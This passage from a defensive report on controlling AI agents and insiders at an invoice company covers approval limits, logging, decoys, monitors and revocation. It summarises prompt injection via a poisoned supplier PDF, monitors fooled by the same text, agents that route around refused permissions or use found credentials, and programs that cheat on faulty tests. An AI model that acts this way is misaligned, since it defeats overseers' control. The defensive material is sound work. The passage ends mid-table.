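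Surveys suggest a much bigger problem. The security vendor Trellix commissioned an agency to question 600 heads of security in August and September 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة جديدة* ("A new study"). All worked at companies with more than 1,000 employees. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* reports that 95% of the companies had linked an AI agent or other autonomous system to an insider incident in the previous 12 months. Among the 587 companies that had experienced any insider incident, the average shares were:

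- 43% careless or accidental acts by employees and other trusted users
- 29% deliberate abuse by those people
- 28% AI or autonomous systems

Respondents put the time to detect an incident at about seven hours and the time to respond at another eight.

The 95% includes any linked incident, however minor, and a link doesn't mean that the agent caused the harm. The three shares add up to 100%, so each incident apparently went into one category. But some incidents belong in two, such as when a clerk carelessly gives an agent too much access and the agent leaks a file. The shares also vary by country. AI systems account for 29% of incidents in the United Arab Emirates, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE firms lose $2.88m a year to insider security incidents* (2026), and for 20% in Saudi Arabia, though each country had only 40 respondents.

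Other surveys have produced very different results. In PwC's *Insider risk* (2026), 33% of respondents reported an insider incident within 12 months, compared with 98% in Trellix's survey. A survey by DTEX, another vendor, put the time to contain an incident at 67 days, and only 19% of its respondents classed agents as equivalent to human insiders (Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m*). In Trellix's survey, 78% included agents and machine identities in their definition of insider risk. The surveys used different questions and samples, and containing an incident may take longer than responding to it, but the gaps are too large for any of these figures to serve as a general rate.

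Trellix also sells products for this problem. Its survey is reasonable evidence of what security chiefs at large companies believe, including that people still cause most insider incidents, but it can't show how often employees misuse agents or how much harm results.

### Counting people, not agents

Under separation of duties, an old accounting rule, the person who prepares a payment can't also approve it. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a version for agents, with separate roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", and approval by several agents for moderate-risk actions. This helps when one agent makes a mistake or an attacker takes control of it, but not when the same person instructs all the agents.

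The invoice company should therefore trace each step back to people:

people behind a step = whoever requested it + anyone who can change the agent that performs it without review

Two steps are separate only if no one person controls both. Suppose a manager uses an agent that releases payments matching a checklist, and the clerk who requests payments also maintains the checklist. The logs contain a request from the clerk and an approval from the manager, but the clerk controls both steps because they can rewrite the checklist to match their own request.

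The payment system can enforce the first half of the rule because the token keeps the clerk's identity through each handover. To enforce the second half, it needs a list of who can edit each agent. If a supplier's email started the chain, the clerk who releases the payment counts as the first person, and a large payment needs a second person.

The second approver has to act from their own account, through a channel that no agent can operate. If an agent can log in as the manager, anyone who controls the agent can approve requests as the manager. A separate channel also protects against impersonation. An employee of the engineering company Arup transferred $25 million to an attacker who posed as its chief financial officer. Ira Winkler, a security executive quoted by TechTarget, says the employee should have asked the real officer to approve the payment from their own account.

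Two people can still collude. Rotating approvers, so that the clerk can't choose who reviews a request, makes that harder.

### Four payments of €4,500

A clerk at the invoice company has a limit of €5,000 per payment. The clerk has added a friend's business to the supplier database and asks the payment agent to pay four €4,500 invoices from it. The invoices have different numbers, so the rule against paying an invoice twice doesn't apply. Each payment is within the clerk's limit, and the €18,000 total is within the agent's €20,000 ceiling.

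A cumulative limit also counts earlier payments. In this example, the company sends a payment to a second approver if it would bring one clerk's total payments to one supplier above €10,000 in seven days.

| Payment | Limit of €5,000 per payment | Total if all are paid | With the cumulative limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, €4,500 | Passes | €4,500 | Passes |
| Second, €4,500 | Passes | €9,000 | Passes |
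| Third, €4,500 | Passes | €13,500 | Waits for a second approver |
| Fourth, €4,500 | Passes | €18,000 | Waits for a second approver |

The most the clerk can take alone falls from €18,000 to €9,000. A lower limit would reduce this amount further but would send more legitimate payments to the approver.

The payment system should keep the totals. If each agent kept its own, the clerk could use four agents, and each would count only one payment of €4,500. The system also needs separate totals for each clerk, supplier and destination account, since a clerk could set up four suppliers that share one bank account.

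The seven days should be a rolling period. If the total reset every Monday, the clerk could request two payments late on Sunday and two just after midnight, and all €18,000 would go through. Agents also make it easy to send all four requests at once. If the system checks all four before it records any of them, each check finds a total of zero and passes. The system should therefore reserve each amount during the check and release it if the payment fails.

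A patient clerk can stay under any limit and still take a large sum. For example, two payments of €4,500 every week add up to €468,000 a year, so someone should regularly review new suppliers and payments just below a threshold. The clerk's scheme also started with a false supplier, so the company could have stopped it at that point by requiring a second person to approve each new supplier and each change of bank account.

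### Changes to agents, and employees who leave

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends detecting edits to an agent by cryptographically checking that its task definitions are intact and comparing its current goals with an approved baseline. It also recommends having a way to return to an earlier version. The checks detect unapproved changes, but they don't help if a dishonest administrator can approve their own changes. Someone other than the person making a change should review it, and the authorisation server should refuse tokens to an agent whose instructions don't match the reviewed version.

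Adding to an agent's access or removing a check should take two people, but a single person should be able to stop an agent or reduce its access at any hour.

Memory is harder to control, because an agent writes to it during ordinary work and nobody can review every note. The company can keep rules and exceptions in a reviewed file that the agent can read but not change, and let other notes expire after, say, 30 days. The policy engine shouldn't read the agent's memory. A planted note exempting a supplier from checks may then mislead the model, but it won't change the engine's decision.

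Employees who leave can keep access through their agents. Juncker describes an employee who gave a research agent their own credentials. The agent copied the organisation's entire OneDrive file storage to a cloud account. When the employee later left, IT didn't disable the login, and the agent kept running until security tools detected the volume of its activity. Like the marketing story, this is a vendor's account of an unnamed organisation, but it resembles the Opexus failure, which required only one working login.

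Before a dismissal meeting, the company can use its inventory to list the logins, keys, OAuth grants and scheduled jobs of each person being dismissed, and the agents they own or can edit. An administrator should disable each person's access to everything on their list as the meeting starts.

When someone leaves, any agent that acts with their rights should stop at once. A company agent, such as the payment agent, can keep running under its deputy owner during the 14-day handover, but the leaver must no longer be able to instruct or edit it. After a dismissal for misconduct, someone should also review the person's recent changes to agents' instructions and memory, because a planted rule will remain after the account that created it is closed.

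### Which actions need a person's approval

Too many approval requests lead to consent fatigue, in which people approve by reflex. NIST compares it to "MFA bombing", an attack in which attackers send login prompts to someone's phone until the person accepts one. An insider could similarly hide a harmful request among dozens of routine ones sent to a tired approver.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives some evidence of fatigue. It examined 290 reports of agents' problems with files, and inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the request. For instance, it showed a script's name but not what the script would do.

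Companies can also misread approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A system that starts allowing an action automatically after ten approvals may therefore be relying on someone who had stopped reading the requests.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a way to send people fewer requests. Software first refuses anything on a deny list, then allows anything low-risk, and sends only the rest to a person. The sorting depends on whether anyone can undo the action and how much damage it would do if it were wrong. At the invoice company, the result might look like this:

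| Action | Can the company undo it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a supplier | Nothing to undo | Allow |
| Draft a reply | Yes | Allow |
| Pay an invoice within every limit, to the account on record | Rarely | One clerk releases it |
| Make a payment that exceeds a single or cumulative limit | Rarely | A second person approves it |
| Change a supplier's bank account | Yes, until money leaves | A second person approves it, after a phone call to the supplier |
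| Change the payment agent's instructions | Yes, but not payments made in the meantime | A second person approves it |
| Delete logs through an agent | No | Refuse |

The Australian Signals Directorate says system designers or operators, rather than the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Otherwise, a misled agent could classify its own request as harmless.

Approving a whole job at once can also cut the number of prompts. NIST mentions "flight plans", in which a person approves the agent's planned actions in advance. This works well for paying ten known invoices, as long as the system requires new approval if the agent changes an amount or a recipient.

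### How well approvers catch bad requests

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested approvers on requests whose harm may depend on earlier steps. In its main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A prompt injection in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the final request reveals the problem.

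The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each one 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Four groups of 20 saw different amounts of information.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
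| Those details, the user's original restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Information made the biggest difference. The gain from rearranging the facts is less certain. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% range ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Where the harm depended on a chain of steps, the last two groups each approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests.

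Even the best group let through about a quarter of the unsafe requests. If two approvers with that error rate judged independently, they would both approve about 6% (0.242²). With the short description, they would both approve 30%. But two approvers would also block more legitimate requests, since at least one would refuse about 26% of them (1 − 0.858²). The benefit of a second person is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because both see the same misleading screen and each may rely on the other.

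Approvers at work may do worse than the volunteers in the study. Half of the study's requests were unsafe, while a clerk might see one bad payment in a thousand and stop expecting any. An insider can also tell the approver that a request is urgent. At 33.2 seconds each, 200 requests a day would take almost two hours, and few people would stay careful for that long.

The approach still suggests a better prompt for the four payments. The clerk's third request could appear as "Pay €4,500 to this supplier", which looks routine. The prompt could instead show that this is the clerk's third request in one day to pay this new supplier, and that it would bring the total to €13,500. The payment system should write that text from its own records, because an agent's description could leave out the earlier payments.

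Software can also catch some of these requests before a person sees them. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which data went into each file, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When the monitor could block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. A rule such as "raw invoice rows never leave the company" should therefore go in the policy engine, and people should decide the cases that no rule settles.

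However, people often avoid deciding cases in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action individually, one relied on a model to review actions, and one wrote its own rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, setting each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never".

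The rule-writing group let through 148 of the overreaching actions, about 60%. Its block rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group that had to approve or reject every action, and 14.5 points lower than that of the group with the reviewing model. Its participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They approved 133 of the 148 actions themselves, and the other 15 ran automatically.

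The categories may explain some of this, because three of the four covered both actions the task required and actions that overreached. A "never" rule on spending, for example, would have blocked purchases the user wanted. A company can write narrower rules, such as "never pay an account that isn't on record", and it has staff whose job is to write them. But if it marks most actions "ask", it will probably get the same result as Yan's participants.

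When someone refuses an agent's request, the system also has to block other ways of getting the same result. One participant in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several permissions, and the agent carried on by another route. If an approver rejects the third payment, the system should block further payments from that clerk to that supplier until someone has investigated. Otherwise, the clerk can ask again under another invoice number, and a less careful approver might accept.

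### How far to monitor employees

Agents give employers new reasons to watch their staff. In Trellix's survey, 63% of respondents said they didn't have enough visibility into how employees use AI tools.

Vendors argue for behavioural monitoring, in which software learns a person's usual activity and flags departures from it. A survey behind Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem* attributes average savings of $5.1 million to such monitoring. The estimate comes from an industry that sells these tools, and companies that buy them may differ in other ways from those that don't. Aviv Nahum, the chief executive of a security company, says in a column for SC Media (2026) that most programmes get stuck at flagging unusual behaviour, because a deviation isn't the same as a risk. He wants systems that investigate the reasons for an action, and more cooperation with legal and personnel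 departments.

However, investigating reasons requires more personal information. An employee's conversations with an AI assistant may mention an illness, a complaint about a manager or plans to join a union. Employees who know that someone reads these conversations may move to private tools that the company can't monitor. The collected records are also a target for insiders. According to the Justice Department, Sohaib Akhter looked up the password of a person who had filed a complaint with a federal employment agency, and someone then used it to get into that person's email.

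The law also limits monitoring. In Trellix's survey, the most common barrier to detecting insider incidents was privacy, legal and compliance restrictions on monitoring, named by 46% of respondents. That figure doesn't distinguish respondents who had run into an actual prohibition from those who were unsure of the rules. The rules differ between countries, so a company with staff in several may need a separate legal opinion for each.

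The invoice company can avoid much of this conflict by monitoring its agents and payments more closely than its people. It needs a full record of who asked the payment agent for what, which is ordinary financial evidence, but it doesn't need to read every question a clerk asks a writing assistant. If the company has a specific suspicion about an employee, two people, one of them from outside the security team, could authorise a search of that employee's conversations for a limited period. The company should tell staff these rules in advance.

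Cumulative limits, second approvers and narrow permissions work without monitoring employees' behaviour. They can't stop a clerk from photographing a screen or pasting a supplier list into a private chatbot, so there is still some case for monitoring, mainly where staff handle data that would be valuable outside the company.

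## Tracing actions, detecting misuse and revoking access

To monitor its payments more closely than it monitors its staff, the invoice company needs logs that let an investigator trace any payment to a person. The logs also help the company notice misuse. Someone then has to cut off an agent that may be making 20 calls a minute and has already handed work to other agents.

### What a log entry should contain

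Suppose a clerk asks the agents to pay invoice 4471, for €1,200. The table compares a complete log entry for that payment with the one the payment system recorded when all four plugins shared a service account.

| Field | Complete entry | Old entry |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:02:14 UTC | 10:02:14 UTC |
| Requester | Clerk 17 | Missing |
| Acting agent | Payment agent, copy 3 | "Service account" |
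| Version | Fingerprints of its code and instructions, and the model version | Missing |
| Chain | Clerk 17, then invoice agent copy 6, then payment agent copy 3 | Missing |
| Task | Pay invoice 4471, transaction 88213 | Missing |
| Credential | Token number 5521, for creating payments, expires 10:03 | Missing |
| Inputs | €1,200 (supplier PDF, confirmed by clerk); account number (supplier database); fingerprint of the PDF | Missing |
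| Policy decision | Allowed under rule set 41: invoice unpaid, amount within limits, account matches record | Missing |
| Result | Payment 90417 sent, €1,200 | Payment 90417 sent, €1,200 |

An investigator who starts with payment 90417 can look up its transaction number, find every other entry that contains it and follow the steps from the clerk's request to the transfer. With the old entry, the investigator could only ask around to find out what was running at 10:02. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a shared transaction number and suggests sorting the entries by their depth in the delegation chain.

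The coalition's list of fields omits an action's inputs and result. That omission would make the poisoned invoice hard to detect, because the requester, the chain, the token and the limits all look correct. The only sign of trouble would be the label "supplier PDF" next to the account number.

The log should also record refused requests. Three refused attempts by an agent to make a €12,000 payment do no damage, but they may be the first visible sign of an attack. Each entry should give the token's number and never the token itself, because anyone who can read the log could otherwise use the token.

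Logging everything an agent reads and writes produces a lot of data. According to the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, much of it may be repetitive or irrelevant to oversight. The company can keep short log entries for years and store the full prompts and documents separately, with tighter access and an earlier deletion date. The document fingerprint in a log entry shows whether a stored document is the one the agent read, but nobody can rebuild a deleted document from it.

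### Protecting the log

A log is tamper-evident if any later change to it leaves a trace. The usual method is to give each entry a fingerprint that also covers the fingerprint before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

The function H computes each fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find a different text with the same fingerprint. If an administrator changes entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches. Correcting that fingerprint breaks the match at entry 501, and so on to the end of the file.

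An administrator with full control of the log file could recalculate all the fingerprints, or delete the latest entries and leave a shorter chain that still passes verification. The log server should therefore send the newest fingerprint every minute to a system that this administrator can't change. An attacker can then rewrite at most the last minute of entries undetected. The chain detects changes but doesn't prevent them, so the company also needs a second copy of the entries in storage that doesn't allow edits.

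None of this helps if an entry is false when it is written. A hijacked payment agent that writes its own log could record the right supplier while paying the wrong one, or record nothing, and the chain would still be valid. The entries should therefore come from the software around the agent: the authorisation server, the policy engine, the plugins and the payment system. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends denying agents write access to logs and using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs. An agent's explanation of what it did is worth keeping, but it needs to be checked.

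### Rules and baselines

A fixed rule raises an alert when a particular event happens. At the invoice company, one rule might flag any attempt by the document parser to open a network connection, and another might flag any call from the mail agent to the payment agent. Rules are simple to run and explain, and they work well when an agent has a narrow job. In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Brian Golumbeck of the security firm Optiv says that when an agent tries to leave its scope, a company should either stop it or send the request to someone for a decision.

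Someone has to think of each detection rule in advance. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* describes how narrow rules miss new kinds of failure, while broad ones tire out staff with alerts about unusual but legitimate work. It also advises sending agents' records to the monitoring tools a company already has, since a separate console for agents is likely to go unwatched.

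Software can detect misuse without a list of known attacks by comparing an agent's actions with its normal behaviour. For instance, it can flag days when the invoice agent looks up far more or fewer suppliers than usual. This comparison is harder with agents than with ordinary programs because, as the Australian Signals Directorate notes, an agent may take different actions even when the prompts appear identical.

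Suppose, using invented numbers, that the invoice agent averages 40 lookups a day and the software raises an alert at three standard deviations above the average. If the standard deviation is 5, the alert comes at 55 lookups, and a thief who adds 30 lookups to an average day will trigger it. If the agent's behaviour varies more and the standard deviation is 20, the alert comes at 100, and the same 30 lookups on an average day won't trigger it. A new model version can also shift the average, so each version needs its own baseline.

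It helps to measure things that vary less than the agent's steps. An agent may reach the same result in four calls or nine, but the number of payments to new accounts per week should stay fairly steady.

Misuse within an agent's permissions is the hardest kind for rules and baselines to detect. In the Australian Signals Directorate's procurement scenario, the attacker approves payments under a trusted identity, which that identity does every day. The agent makes the usual call with a valid token for an ordinary amount. Jon Baker of AttackIQ, a company that tests security controls, told IT Brew that an outsider's agent may behave much like an internal one pushing against its guardrails. He suggests examining what happened before and after the access.

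For the invoice company, "before" would mean checking that a clerk's request, an order and a delivery exist for each payment. "After" might mean the real supplier phoning to ask why nobody has paid. That call is a reliable sign that something is wrong, but it could come weeks late, so the company should compare suppliers' own statements with its payments every week.

### Decoys

A decoy credential, or canary, is a key that looks real but that no legitimate task requires. Any use of it triggers an alarm, so the company can detect misuse of it without defining normal behaviour.

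*Optional Traps* (2026) tested decoys against a group of AI agents with different attacking roles, alongside one legitimate agent. All their requests passed through a gateway program, which revoked the access of any agent that used the decoy. In one engagement, it caught three agents 39, 54 and 59 seconds after serving them the decoy. It then denied their next 58 requests, including repeat attempts to use the decoy minutes later. Each agent had its own signed identity, so the others kept their access.

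The experiment is less conclusive about how much damage the decoys prevented. No agent managed to export data in one engagement, but all 90 export requests went to an address that didn't exist, so the agents might have failed even without any defence. In another engagement, limits on the agents' time and calls contained them, and the decoys did little.

The decoy also once caught a legitimate agent. The agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it opened a debugging page, found the "leaked" credential there, used it instead and lost its access. Because agents sometimes use credentials they find, a decoy alarm shows that an agent used a credential it should not have, but not that anyone attacked the agent. For an assistant that drafts letters, it is fine to revoke access first and investigate afterwards. For the payment agent, the company should put the decoy somewhere that no ordinary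 job leads to, and have a clerk ready to release urgent payments by hand.

A decoy catches only an attacker who wants more access, because someone misusing the payment agent within its permissions has no reason to touch the decoy.

### A second model, and the rates so far

A second model can also read each action alongside the task behind it and judge whether the two fit. It can detect things that no rule anticipated, such as a lookup of one supplier during a job about another.

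But the reviewing model also reads text from strangers, so a PDF that fools the payment agent may fool its reviewer. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises practices that NIST, the US National Security Agency and CISA published on 16 October 2026 for incidents involving AI agents. The agencies advise operators to assume that a monitored model's output may contain attacks on the monitor, and to have people verify key facts, with cross-checks by models from a different family.

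The detection rates from 2026 differ a great deal, and they come from tests that measured different things.

| Detector | Test | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLocate, which reads a model's attention weights | Unauthorised tool calls from two existing attack collections | 93.4% | 6.7% of legitimate calls |
| Hossain and colleagues' data-tracking monitor | 120 workflows that broke a rule | 89.2% | Not comparable |
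| AI reviewer in Vaid's experiments | 172 programs that cheated on a faulty test | 171 | Not comparable |
| Reviewing model in Yan's trial | Actions beyond what a user had asked for | About 54% | Not comparable |

The 54% comes from Yan's comparison of the group that used the reviewing model with the group that wrote its own rules. Vaid's experiment produced its near-perfect score on one known kind of cheat, which is much easier to look for than open-ended overreach. The invoice company can't use either score to predict how often a reviewer will catch a forged account number, since none of these tests involved one.

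A detector is useful only if staff can keep up with its false alarms. An agent that makes 20 calls a minute makes 28,800 a day. If AttnLocate checked them all and kept its 6.7% false alarm rate, it would flag about 1,930 legitimate calls a day. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take about 16 hours. The company could check only calls that move money or change records, and it could require two signals before alerting anyone, such as a flag from the model and a payment to a new account.

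### How many calls an attacker gets

The number of calls an attacker can make depends on the call rate, the time until detection and the time the agent keeps its access afterwards:

calls = rate × (time to detect + time from detection to loss of access)

Security chiefs told Trellix that they take about seven hours to detect an incident and eight more to respond. At 20 calls a minute, an attacker could make about 8,400 calls before detection and 9,600 during the response, or 18,000 in total. If the company stops renewing the agent's token at the moment of detection, a 15-minute token allows at most 300 more calls instead of 9,600.

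| Situation | Time with access | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker uses a decoy after 59 seconds and the gateway revokes the agent | 1 minute | About 20 |
| Detection after 1 hour, renewals stop, 15-minute token | 1 hour 15 minutes | At most 1,500 |
| Detection after 7 hours, renewals stop, 15-minute token | 7 hours 15 minutes | At most 8,700 |
| Detection after 7 hours, renewals stop, one-hour token | 8 hours | At most 9,600 |
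| Detection after 7 hours, access ends 8 hours later | 15 hours | 18,000 |

Stopping renewals immediately prevents up to 9,300 calls, so an employee on duty should be able to do it without waiting for a meeting. The next most useful step is detecting the attack sooner. Detecting it six hours earlier prevents 7,200 calls, while cutting the token lifetime from 15 minutes to five prevents only 200.

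Seven hours is also slow compared with the fastest attacks. Mondaq's *Frontier AI Models And Cybersecurity Readiness* reports Unit 42's finding that attackers went from first access to data theft in 72 minutes in the fastest cases it investigated. At 20 calls a minute, that is enough time for 1,440 calls.

The arithmetic holds only if the agent can't make calls faster. A hijacked agent might make 200 calls a minute, so the plugins need to enforce a rate limit. A rate limit doesn't restrict how much data each call can return, and the Drift attacker copied Cloudflare's support cases with a single bulk export.

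### The response, in order

The company stops launching new copies of the agent, holds its task queue and pauses any running copies. Pausing preserves the agent's memory and current context, which shutting down the machine might destroy. The October practices also call for pausing similar agents, since they may have the same weakness. In the meantime, a clerk can handle the affected payments.

To revoke an agent's access, an administrator first suspends its registry entry, so that the authorisation server refuses to renew or exchange its tokens, and then cancels the tokens that other agents obtained through it. If the administrator started with those other agents, a compromised parent agent could create more of them.

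After revoking the agent's access, responders should replace every secret the agent could read, even if the logs don't show that the secret was used, because an attacker may have copied it for later. If they replace the secrets before revoking access, the agent may read the new ones too.

The company quarantines a compromised agent's memory and plugins, because a planted note or malicious plugin would also hijack the rebuilt agent. It keeps copies for the investigation but doesn't load them into the replacement.

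Whoever relied on the agent needs a warning, and the inventory lists the agents that use its output. At the invoice company, someone holds any payment that depended on the agent's messages, asks the bank to recall any of those payments already sent, and contacts the suppliers involved.

Investigators use the transaction numbers to reconstruct what happened. Rerunning the same prompt may help them understand the failure, but it can't replace the log because the second run can go differently.

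To restore operation, the October practices recommend rebuilding from verified versions of the code and settings, and checking that monitoring, logging and shutdown work before restarting. They also suggest replaying the incident to see whether the strengthened controls would have caught it, and recording the remaining risk that someone has accepted.

Those practices are voluntary, and the three agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents. Their term "SI control incident" (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI) covers significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take. An agent that follows a prompt injection counts as instructed, so the definition would exclude the poisoned invoice. The containment steps are just as useful in that case, because the company seldom knows at the start whether an attacker was involved.

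### Why revoked access survives

Suppose the payment agent schedules a transfer for midnight. At 18:00 the company cancels the task, revokes the token and confirms that the agent's process has ended. The payment system has already accepted the transfer and doesn't check the token again, so the money still leaves at midnight.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how authority can survive revocation in queues, scheduled jobs, reservations and credentials that the agent created earlier. Cancelling a task under MCP or A2A doesn't guarantee that it stops, because both protocols treat cancellation as a request that the other side tries to carry out. The paper also cites tests in which the stop controls of agent frameworks left orphaned tasks running or ran work a second time.

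One proposal combines a cut with fences. The cut stops the issuer from creating any new authority under the cancelled grant. A fence is a check at each service that can cause an effect. It refuses any action that depends on that grant at the moment the action would be committed. In simulated tests, three runs that only cancelled the task or only made the cut still let through an action scheduled earlier. The action was refused in the two runs that used both the cut and fences. All 17 test cases came out as predicted, but no real outside service took part.

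For the invoice company, the fence belongs in the payment system. Each scheduled transfer keeps its grant number, and the system checks that number against a list of cancelled grants just before it sends the money. Zhu and Wang's design also returns "indeterminate" when a service doesn't answer, and never reports a timeout as a success. A response team could apply the same rule in a spreadsheet by marking each service as closed, open or unknown.

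Cancelling too much is also a risk, because several people may rely on the same agent. If one clerk's account is compromised, the company should cancel the work that depends on that clerk and let the payment agent continue for the others. *VERA* (2026) addresses this problem for chains that cross companies, where an agent may have several parents and only one link must be revoked. If the payment agent itself is compromised, every link to it must be revoked.

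A stop command sent to a list of machines can also miss copies of an agent. Ten copies of the invoice agent may be running at month end, with an eleventh on a developer's laptop that isn't on the list. Unless they hold static keys, all copies have to renew their credentials with the same issuer, so refusing renewals also cuts off the copies nobody remembered.

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes earlier work on "heartbeat-bound" credentials, which give a helper agent access only while its parent periodically proves that it is still running. Stopping the parent therefore ends its helpers' access after a limited delay. With a 30-second heartbeat, a helper making 20 calls a minute can make at most ten more. But a brief failure of the parent also cuts off all its helpers.

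Some services accept a revoked token until it expires, and others require no token at all. Padilla found that static tokens on internet-facing MCP servers frequently had predictable or empty values, and counted 687 tools that could run system commands and required no login. When a plugin requires no login, the company can only block the network connection or switch the plugin off.

### Broadcasting a revocation

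The invoice company can tell its own payment system to reject a grant. Notifying twenty outside services one by one takes longer, and a person doing it at night is likely to make mistakes. The Shared Signals Framework, a set of standards from the OpenID Foundation, lets one system notify many others.

Darimont's *Introduction to the Shared Signals Framework* describes how a service subscribes to a stream of events from a transmitter, such as a company's identity provider. When an event occurs, the transmitter signs a short message that names the subject and the type of event. It either sends the message at once or holds it until the subscriber next checks for messages. One set of events, CAEP, covers changes during a session, such as "session revoked" or "credential change". Another, RISC, covers account problems, such as a compromised credential or a disabled account.

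The three specifications became final in September 2025. CAEP mentions access for "human or robotic users", so a company can use it for agents. But none of the event types that Darimont lists covers delegation from one agent to another. A subscriber notified that the payment agent's session has ended still has to work out which tokens derive from that session.

Nobody seems to know how many services support the framework. Darimont lists 15 adopters, including Apple, Cisco, Google, IBM and Okta, 13 of them from a survey at an industry event in January 2025. In the OpenID Foundation's *WG Meeting* (2025), minutes from December 2025, members of the standard's working group said they wanted more companies that sell online software to adopt it. They also discussed the lack of a directory of supporters, and one said that inexact marketing leads people to believe some vendors support the framework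 when they don't.

Support can also be partial. Google (2025) announced its Workspace receiver as a closed beta. SailPoint, which sells identity software, documents five CAEP event types that its product can receive but only one, "session revoked", that it can send. The July 2026 edition of the OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) doesn't require a product to support every use case it describes. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor which events its product sends and receives, and what the product does on receiving one, because a service can record "session revoked" and still let the session continue.

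Until more outside services subscribe, the company needs a written list of those that don't, with the page or phone number for cancelling access at each.

### When another company holds the logs

The payment agent sometimes asks a supplier's billing agent about an invoice. If something goes wrong, the two companies' logs are hard to match because the supplier's entries use different transaction numbers and perhaps a clock that runs two minutes fast. The simplest fix is for each side to send its transaction number with the request and the other to log it. Contracts should also say how long both will keep their logs and how soon each must answer the other's questions.

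A company that another organisation's agent has broken into is in a weaker position, because it has no contract and no transaction number. Its own logs can show which account the agent used, when, from which network address, and what it read or changed. Only the operator has information about what instructions the agent had, whether other copies were involved and where the data went next.

The October practices ask operators to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those that weren't the final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with them. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026), who co-founded a security company, considers the victim's side and regards the agent's account of its actions as a claim, not evidence. This seems right, since a transcript may contain the agent's mistaken beliefs about what it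 did. A victim can check the transcript's times and requests against its own logs and treat whatever doesn't match as unexplained.

That works only if the logs still exist. Parnes cites delays of 72 days, 84 days and about four months, so a company that deletes its access logs after 60 days might have nothing left to compare when it hears from the operator.

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to adapt its main incident-response guide to AI and to examine how logging should change. Participants in the workshop behind the plan stressed that responders need access to evidence and a clear division of responsibilities among vendors and partners.

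Easier tracing reduces privacy. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a session on tracing agents' delegations at a November meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. If services can link an agent's actions to each other and to the person who delegated them, they could infer from those tasks that the person is ill or looking for a job.

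Flanagan also notes that a service can establish an agent's authority without knowing who gave it. The invoice company can do this with its suppliers by sending a new transaction number with each request and keeping the clerk's name in its own log. If a supplier reports a problem, the company can use the number to find the clerk, but the supplier cannot tell whether two requests came from the same person.

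## Testing the controls and deciding what agents may do

The invoice company now has its controls on paper, but the running system may not match them. Someone may have left the old shared account switched on, or the payment system may check a token's scope but not the amount. The company needs to find such gaps before it lets its agents handle more money.

### A test that starts after the break-in

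An assumed-breach test gives the tester a foothold inside the company's systems at the start and measures what they can do with it. Many other security tests start outside, and some testers never get in. Assumed-breach testing suits a system of agents because an outsider can get a foothold by emailing a malicious PDF or by stealing the company's tokens from a supplier.

The tester works through the inventory, treating each plugin, credential, agent and employee role as a hostile foothold. They swap a plugin for a version they control, copy a credential, or log in to a test account with a clerk's rights. For an agent, they write its messages and tool calls by hand. This shows the worst that any prompt injection could make the agent do, without the tester having to find one that works.

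Testers use a copy of the system with invented suppliers and a payment system that moves no money. The copy must have the same permissions as the live system, so an administrator should export both sets and compare them. In each test, the tester tries to send money to their own account, copy the mailbox, create a new credential and erase the evidence. They record what they reached, which requests the system refused, when the first alert went out and when their access actually ended. The staff who watch the alerts shouldn't know the date of the test.

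Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) describes guidance by specialists from Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They propose counting "attack surface minutes", the time a weakness stays exploitable before controls contain it. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop discussed tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an agent failure. These exercises cost little but show only what people expect the system to do.

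The invoice company's results might look like this. The times are illustrative and based on features of the design, such as a weekly comparison with suppliers' statements.

| Hostile part | Reach before the controls | Reach after | Noticed before | Noticed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
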